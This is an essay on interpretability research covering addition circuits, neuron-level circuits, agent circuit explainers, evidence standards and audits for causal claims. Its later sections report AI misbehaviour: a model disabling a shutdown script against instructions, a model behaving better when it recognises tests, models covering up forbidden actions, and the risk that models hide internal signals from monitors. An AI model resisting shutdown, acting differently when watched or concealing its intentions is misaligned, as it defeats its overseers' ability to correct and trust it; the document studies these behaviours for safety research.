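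When the team reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The last digit changed but the rough size did not, as expected if the model computes them by separate routes. The 8 is also the last digit of 9 plus 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The experiment therefore supports the separation of the routes better than it supports any exact account of how the model calculates the last digit.

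Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already described addition as a "bag of heuristics", after studying single neurons in open models. Some neurons respond to properties of the two numbers, others to properties of the result, such as its approximate size or its remainder. The answer comes from many of these partial rules combined, not from any single neuron. Ameisen and colleagues found similar features in Haiku and mapped the connections between them, calling the result a "graph of heuristics".

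Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers and found that a few directions in the activity track a number's size and its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Much of the model's ability to add survived when they kept only those directions. They proposed that the model adds angles around these cycles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. As with the networks that combine shuffles, the test shows that the model can use the information in these directions, but not how it does so.

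These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A rule about the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and any repeating pattern can be written as a sum of waves, so the same neuron could be described as following a heuristic or as doing trigonometry. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for totals that begin with 95, and they suggest that a description based on waves leaves out part of what the model does.

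There is a mathematical reason to expect some intermediate step. A feature that responds to any two numbers adding to 5 would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input would have to be above zero for both. If the model computed the feature directly from the separate numbers, that input would be one amount for the first number plus another for the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter two would also have to be above zero, and the feature would fire on a wrong sum. The model therefore can't go from the separate numbers to such a feature in one step. This doesn't show that the intermediate step is a table, because the same constraint applies to the wave-shaped neurons in the pizza algorithm.

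The method may also have made the steps look more like a table than they are. Olah notes that a transcoder could approximate a continuous shape, such as a circle, with many separate features. If Haiku places numbers around a circle, a transcoder trained to use few features at a time might cut the circle into pieces, each of which would look like a table entry. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones could be artefacts of periodic representations.

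The three studies used different models, prompts and units of analysis, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is about the models. A better test would apply the rival accounts to one model. If the model looks up sums in a table, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should harm its answer to 36 + 59 much more than its answer to 37 + 58, although both totals are 95. If it adds by rotating around a circle, moving one number's representation a fixed distance around the circle should shift the last digit of the answer by the same amount, whatever the other number is.

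The addition example also shows that a feature's label can be wrong. Based on ordinary text, the team first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. Only by testing the full grid of sums did they find that it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is no such grid for features about refusals or unknown people, so similar mistakes would be harder to notice.

### Finding circuits in the model itself

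Researchers can avoid the risk of an unfaithful replacement by building the graph from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this, using gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. On two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

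This is stronger evidence about the model than the same experiment on a replacement, because the neurons certainly exist in the model. But the circuit could still be incomplete. Controlling one choice, such as between "is" and "are", is also easier than preserving nearly all of a model's predictions, which inneratom-ai required.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how readable neurons are. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons after setting weak activations to zero, and the transcoders did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and graph quality. The 2026 studies of neurons reached a more favourable conclusion, using different models and tests. Shone and Dunlap, for example, moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to follow a neuron-level circuit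 from one layer to the next, and weakens one reason for learning new features.

Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. They trained small transformers with most of the weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the models that wasn't needed for simple, hand-written tasks. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their parts corresponded to recognisable concepts. These circuits consist of the model's own connections, so researchers don't need to check whether a replacement model works the same way as the original.

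At a fixed size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also come from models trained to be interpretable, so they may not show how an ordinary model does the same task. The group had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing ones.

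### Agents that explain circuits

Explaining the parts of a circuit takes a lot of skilled work, and language-model agents can now do some of it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small transformers with planted circuits, based on InterpBench. They gave the agent the circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each of the 163 components, the agent observed the component's activity, proposed what the component does, designed an intervention to test the proposal, and wrote and ran the code. If the agent judged that the result contradicted its proposal, it tried another proposal.

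One model, for example, tracks the proportion of "x", as Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer does. The correct explanation is that an MLP marks each "x" and a head in the next layer averages the marks. The agents had to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its specific function, and identify the overall task.

| Model running the agent | Right category | Description score (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Code that ran without error |
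|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Choosing a component's category is the easiest part. An agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen chose correctly for two-thirds of the components but described most of them badly. The description score gives half credit for a partly correct answer, so even the best agents were far from reliable about what a component does. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of 68 descriptions.

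The stronger agents usually proposed something that fitted their observations. They more often failed at later stages, through incomplete tests, faulty code or proposals they left unresolved. Because the agent also decides whether its own test has succeeded, an incomplete test can lead it to call a plausible guess "validated". Newer models may write better code and tests, but they would still need the same check against known answers.

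The planted circuits had only about two components on average, and the agents didn't have to find them. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results are encouraging, though the agents may have remembered some of the published explanation. The group had left the indirect-object circuits out of the main benchmark for that reason.

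### What safety researchers now ask of the evidence

Two of the leading groups no longer treat a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team moved towards problems with more direct practical tests (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team made a similar shift, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need to inspect the models' internal activity. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real misbehaviour by models, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

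Such an investigation may need only one well-supported claim, for example that the model represented an action as forbidden and that this affected what it did next. That is much less to establish than a full circuit. But the evidence has to hold on the unusual prompt where the misbehaviour occurred, and the attribution graph for one such prompt, the scrambled request for malware, consisted almost entirely of errors.

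## What should be shown before a function is claimed?

In 2026 several groups proposed rules for the evidence behind a claim such as "this head moves names". Some of the rules concern wording, because authors often describe a result in stronger terms than the experiment justifies. Others would require authors to state their assumptions or run particular experiments.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

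*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. Pearl's ladder sorts questions into three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next level up. The first level, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different.

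Suppose a classifier can predict from the activity in one layer of a model whether the model will refuse a harmful request. The model might not use that activity to refuse, because something in an earlier layer could cause both the activity and the refusal. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. But other parts of the model could also cause refusal, and the effect might disappear when someone tries a new trick to make the model comply. A counterfactual claim would be that a certain change in activity would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a trick had worked.

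A counterfactual claim about a single prompt is easier to test in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't give a patient both a drug and a placebo under identical conditions, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one head changed. The researcher only has to state what stays fixed, for example whether later heads may respond to the change. Claims that use phrases such as "computes" or "the circuit" are much harder to support, because they suggest that a part does the same thing on every relevant input, or that nothing else does it. Joshi and colleagues put these claims at the counterfactual level too, so that level includes both claims that one extra run can test and claims that may be impossible to establish.

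They also ask authors to say which rival explanations the evidence can't separate. For example, if the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature labelled "honesty" might actually track formality. Testing the feature on honest but casual answers would help distinguish the two.

Under their checklist, authors state what quantity they measured, which level of evidence the method provides, and which level the claim needs. If the claim needs stronger evidence than the method provides, the authors should run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the settings they varied, and the models and tasks the claim applies to.

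### Writing down the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) take their standard from econometrics, where economists who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to state the assumptions that let them infer this from their data. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same in a numbered section. For each main assumption, authors would give a test, an analysis of how the conclusions change if the assumption is false, or a finding that would count against it. The abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and on what basis.

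They list assumptions that the usual measurements leave untested:

| Result | Assumption behind the causal claim |
|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect follows a route that the model normally uses |
| Activating a learned feature changes the behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model, not one of many possible ways to divide up its activity |
| A network matches an algorithm under interchange interventions | The search found a real correspondence and didn't create one |
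| Ablating a neuron has no effect | The information isn't spread across other neurons |

The first three have failed in published cases. Makelov and colleagues found patches that worked through a normally dormant route, and Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm perfectly with untrained networks. Lin and Liu cite a study in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the learned features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one, which makes it doubtful that either had found the model's basic units.

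Lin and Liu then show which assumptions the indirect-object paper would have had to state: that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. This example is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who tested the first assumption, which they called completeness, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu also criticise them for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only a year later. Still, a numbered list of assumptions would have made it easier to see which ones nobody had tested.

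Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. The rule also applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors could avoid it by describing their results more neutrally. A label such as "name mover" implies a causal claim without any causal verb, and later papers will repeat the label.

### Rules about the experiments

Hu and colleagues focus more on which experiments researchers run. They raise two questions before distinguishing between causal relevance, causal role and organisation, the distinctions introduced earlier with head 9.9. One is whether the researcher has chosen the right kind of unit. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers excluded the neurons that individually responded to information about a task, and could still read that information from the remaining neurons as a population. A study of only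 the selective neurons would have missed this.

Researchers also need to ask whether the system uses the information they can read from it. In human vision, they can tell from activity in many brain areas what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit their choice of unit once they have an account of the system's organisation. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features that span much the same space. In that case, a claim about the space would be safer than a claim about any one feature.

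Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation should be about the model, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, covers how to choose between explanations that meet these conditions, using explanatory virtues such as accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one account of head 9.9 is that it copies whatever it attends to, and another is a table of its output for each of the 100 names that Wang and colleagues used. Both could fit the data, but the table gives no prediction for a new name. Simplicity is a reason to prefer an account, but it doesn't show that the account is correct. The standard account of induction heads is simple, yet it did badly in causal scrubbing.

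*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) asks researchers to derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before they see the data, and test it on models they did not use to form the idea. They would then intervene with controls, check whether larger changes have larger effects, and test the claim on new kinds of input. This procedure would make it hard to reinterpret a circuit's label after a bad result.

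Other proposals concern how experiments are run and reported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends running a method with several random seeds and reporting which findings recur. It also defines a necessity score as 1 minus the share of the model's performance that remains after ablation. The three name movers together would score only about 0.05, because backup heads take over when they are ablated, so a low score shouldn't count against a claim about what a head normally does. Dhawan recommends stating the model family, the intervention, the method of drawing the circuit and the particular trained network with every claim.

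If researchers keep checking their results and stop when these look good, ordinary tests give too many false positives. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) presents a statistical method that stays valid however often they look. Applied to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and to networks that read handwritten digits, it could certify some claims, but it also showed that the data didn't support some differences between methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) tried an automated checklist on a toy indirect-object circuit. The circuit passed most of the checks, but it hadn't been tested from several starting points, and nobody had explored ties between components, the detail that changed Sheng and Fu's results so much.

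| Proposal | Main demand | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Match the wording to the level of evidence, and list the alternatives and the scope | A cautious sentence can describe a bad experiment |
| Lin and Liu | List the assumptions and test or stress them | Authors can't list an assumption they haven't noticed |
| Hu and colleagues | State the operation and test predictions that separate it from rivals | Researchers still decide how much evidence is enough |
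| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Give a causal, falsifiable account and compare it with others on explanatory virtues | The simplest account may be false |
| Bugaud | Register predictions and test them on new models and inputs | A rival account may make the same predictions |

If a journal could adopt only one of these demands, Hu and colleagues' would probably do the most good. When researchers later revised a claim, such as the one about networks that combine shuffles, the progress came from an experiment or proof on which two accounts disagreed. More careful wording would have made the original papers more accurate, but it wouldn't have revealed the second account.

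### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues measured how often papers claim more than their methods can support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had Claude Opus 4.5 classify each one by the level of evidence its method can provide and the level its wording implies. After excluding one purely conceptual claim, they found that the wording was too strong in 53.5% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44–63%. Most of these claims were one level too strong, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". In 12.4% of all claims, the wording was two levels too strong, for example when a paper reported that a model "encodes" something because a classifier could predict it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overclaiming, 64%. The rate was no higher in abstracts than in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain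 the problem.

The figure depends heavily on how the claims were coded. Excusing 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase lowers it to 47%. When the same model classified the same claims again with a fixed prompt and no human involvement, the rate was 41.9%. Seven language models agreed moderately on what the wording implied (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the target of 0.6 that the group had set in advance. All seven agreed on only about a third of the claims. Humans checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for minor errors about where in the paper a claim appeared.

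The coding rules were also strict, and counted a paper that said a layer "may encode" a fact as if it had left out "may". The group was inconsistent about "encodes", which the coding rules treat as a counterfactual claim but the checklist for authors treats as an association. Under the checklist, it would be acceptable to use the word for a classifier result.

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to treat the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding had described its algorithm too strongly by the coding rules, yet several groups had replicated its results. So the audit measures how easily a reader could conclude too much from a paper, not how many claims about circuits are false.

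In Lin and Liu's smaller audit, one person read ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Eight relied at least partly on a measurement such as faithfulness without separately explaining why it would identify the cause. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods. Because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, these counts don't show how common such omissions are.

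Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no assumptions sections. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, so they could not have seen any such section. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence about assumptions sections, even though one person did all its coding. The two coders also disagreed about what counts as a partial statement of assumptions (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. Depending on how the disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 of the 30 abstracts used a measurement in place of an argument about causes.

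### One head, from correlation to function

The table uses head 9.9 in GPT-2 small to show how much the wording of a claim should change as the evidence grows. Each experiment, if it came out as described, would justify the claim in the next row.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| On these sentences, the more head 9.9 attends to a name, the more its output favours that name | A correlation above 0.81 | Replace what the head sends directly to the logits |
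| On these sentences, the head's direct output favours the right name, on average | Replacing that output lowers the logit difference | Copy in the head's output from a sentence whose answer is "Anna" |
| The head's output specifies which name to favour | "Anna" becomes more likely | Force the head to attend to "apple" and to unfamiliar names |
| The head copies names but not other words | The unfamiliar names become more likely, but "apple" doesn't | Disturb the S-inhibition heads, then restore the head's normal attention by hand |
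| It copies "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads steer it away from "John" | Its attention moves to "John", and restoring its attention removes the head's part of the error | Keep only the copying and measure how much of the head's effect survives on ordinary text |
| Copying names is the head's main job in GPT-2 small | Most of its effect survives | Look for heads with the same job in separately trained models |

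If "apple" became more likely, the fourth claim would have to change to "the head copies whatever it attends to". Writing down the prediction before the test would help, because researchers could otherwise dismiss "apple" as a special case.

Wang and colleagues established the first two claims in the table. They also established much of the fifth by showing that disturbing the S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention. Their copying test partly supports the third and fourth, but it included only names. The closest precedent for testing the last claim is McDougall and colleagues' test of copy suppression on web text.

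A counterfactual claim about one sentence doesn't fit naturally in the table. A researcher could run the usual sentence about Mary and John without head 9.9 and find that the model still answers "Mary" because of the other heads. The model then wouldn't have needed head 9.9 for that answer, but the head could still copy names whenever it is working. Pearl's ladder separates kinds of causal question well, but a function can be well supported even when the counterfactual about a single case is false. Researchers also need something like Hu and colleagues' distinction between relevance and role.

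### Does the standard depend on the use?

Few people need every row of that table. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in December 2025 that researchers should judge their work by whether it helps with a measurable task related to safety, and should try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by reducing the error with which they reconstruct a model's activity. It later thought this work had taught it little, because nobody knew how low the error had to be. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

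The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to understand how the model recognises a test, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders.

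However, the result depends on the claim that the direction represents awareness of being tested. If it does, the 8% is an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But if subtracting the direction also weakens something else, such as the model's caution, some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect. The DeepMind team recognises this difficulty and reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be a useful control.

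Some readers of the post objected to the whole approach. One argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. An older argument on Transformer Circuits Thread was that claims about small enough circuits become mathematical questions, so they could be a foundation for claims about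 whole models, though each claim covers very little of a model's behaviour.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal by moving to stricter tests. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. His group's sparse models show some progress. Their circuits use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks about as complex as the indirect-object one, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. The sparse models' circuits also still work when everything outside them is set to its average over all the training text, which contains less information about the task than an average over similar prompts. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't direct, because his group trained its models to be easy to interpret.

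A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that "full understanding" of a model is possible. The commenter argued that a model contains a great deal of detail about the world, and that nobody can be sure of an answer about the model without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If "full understanding" only means reasonably reliable answers, the commenter added, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter replied that the pragmatic approach can achieve less, because developers who use a signal from inside a model also create pressure for the model to hide it.

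Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic position for a different reason. They argue that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail later. Their examples are edits to a model's facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers that fail on unfamiliar data. In their view, researchers could predict such failures by asking in advance which explanations the evidence leaves open.

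Their logic is right but hard to apply. Nobody can list every alternative explanation of what happens inside a large model, and the DeepMind team learned from tests that its classifiers generalised poorly. The team itself also warns that tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark because it catches a model that writes "I should lie now", but miss strategic deception. Researchers can combine the two positions by choosing a second task on which the most likely alternative explanations would fail. For the lie detector, that task would be detecting lies in which the model never mentions lying.

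### Debugging, science and safety assurance

The same result can be enough for one purpose but not for another, as in another case from the DeepMind team. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

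For debugging, a change that fixes the fault is nearly enough. The developers mainly need to check that it works on similar prompts and doesn't cause new faults. They should also compare it with simpler fixes, but they don't have to know which heads were involved or whether another fix would have worked equally well. If the change is inside the model, an average effect on the right prompts is usually enough evidence, and correctly naming the part they changed matters little.

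"The model resisted because it was confused" is a scientific claim, and the experiment supports it less well. A model that had the goal of finishing its work but yielded to sufficiently direct orders would also comply once the order was clear enough. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the priority equally clear and varying how much work the model has left. A confused model should comply every time, while one with the goal of finishing might resist more when more work remains. If the claim also names a part of the model that weighs the two instructions, it needs the kind of evidence in the table for head 9.9, along with a search for other parts with the same function. Repeating the work on other models would show how general the claim is.

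Safety assurance is harder because the claim has to cover situations that nobody has tested. "This model won't resist shutdown" can be false because of one rare prompt or one route that the researchers missed. Even if the tests are typical of real use, showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests may not be typical, because a model can behave differently when it recognises them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

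How much developers need to know about a model's mechanism also depends on the safeguard. A monitor that warns when a model is about to disable a script needs only a reliable association between its signal and that behaviour, but the association has to hold on new tasks, after later training and when the model tries to hide its intentions. If the safeguard removes the part of the model that produces the behaviour, developers also have to know whether backup components could restore the behaviour. An investigation after an incident is narrower. Developers can rerun the exact prompt without the suspected cause if they saved the prompt, the model's weights and any random choices it made.
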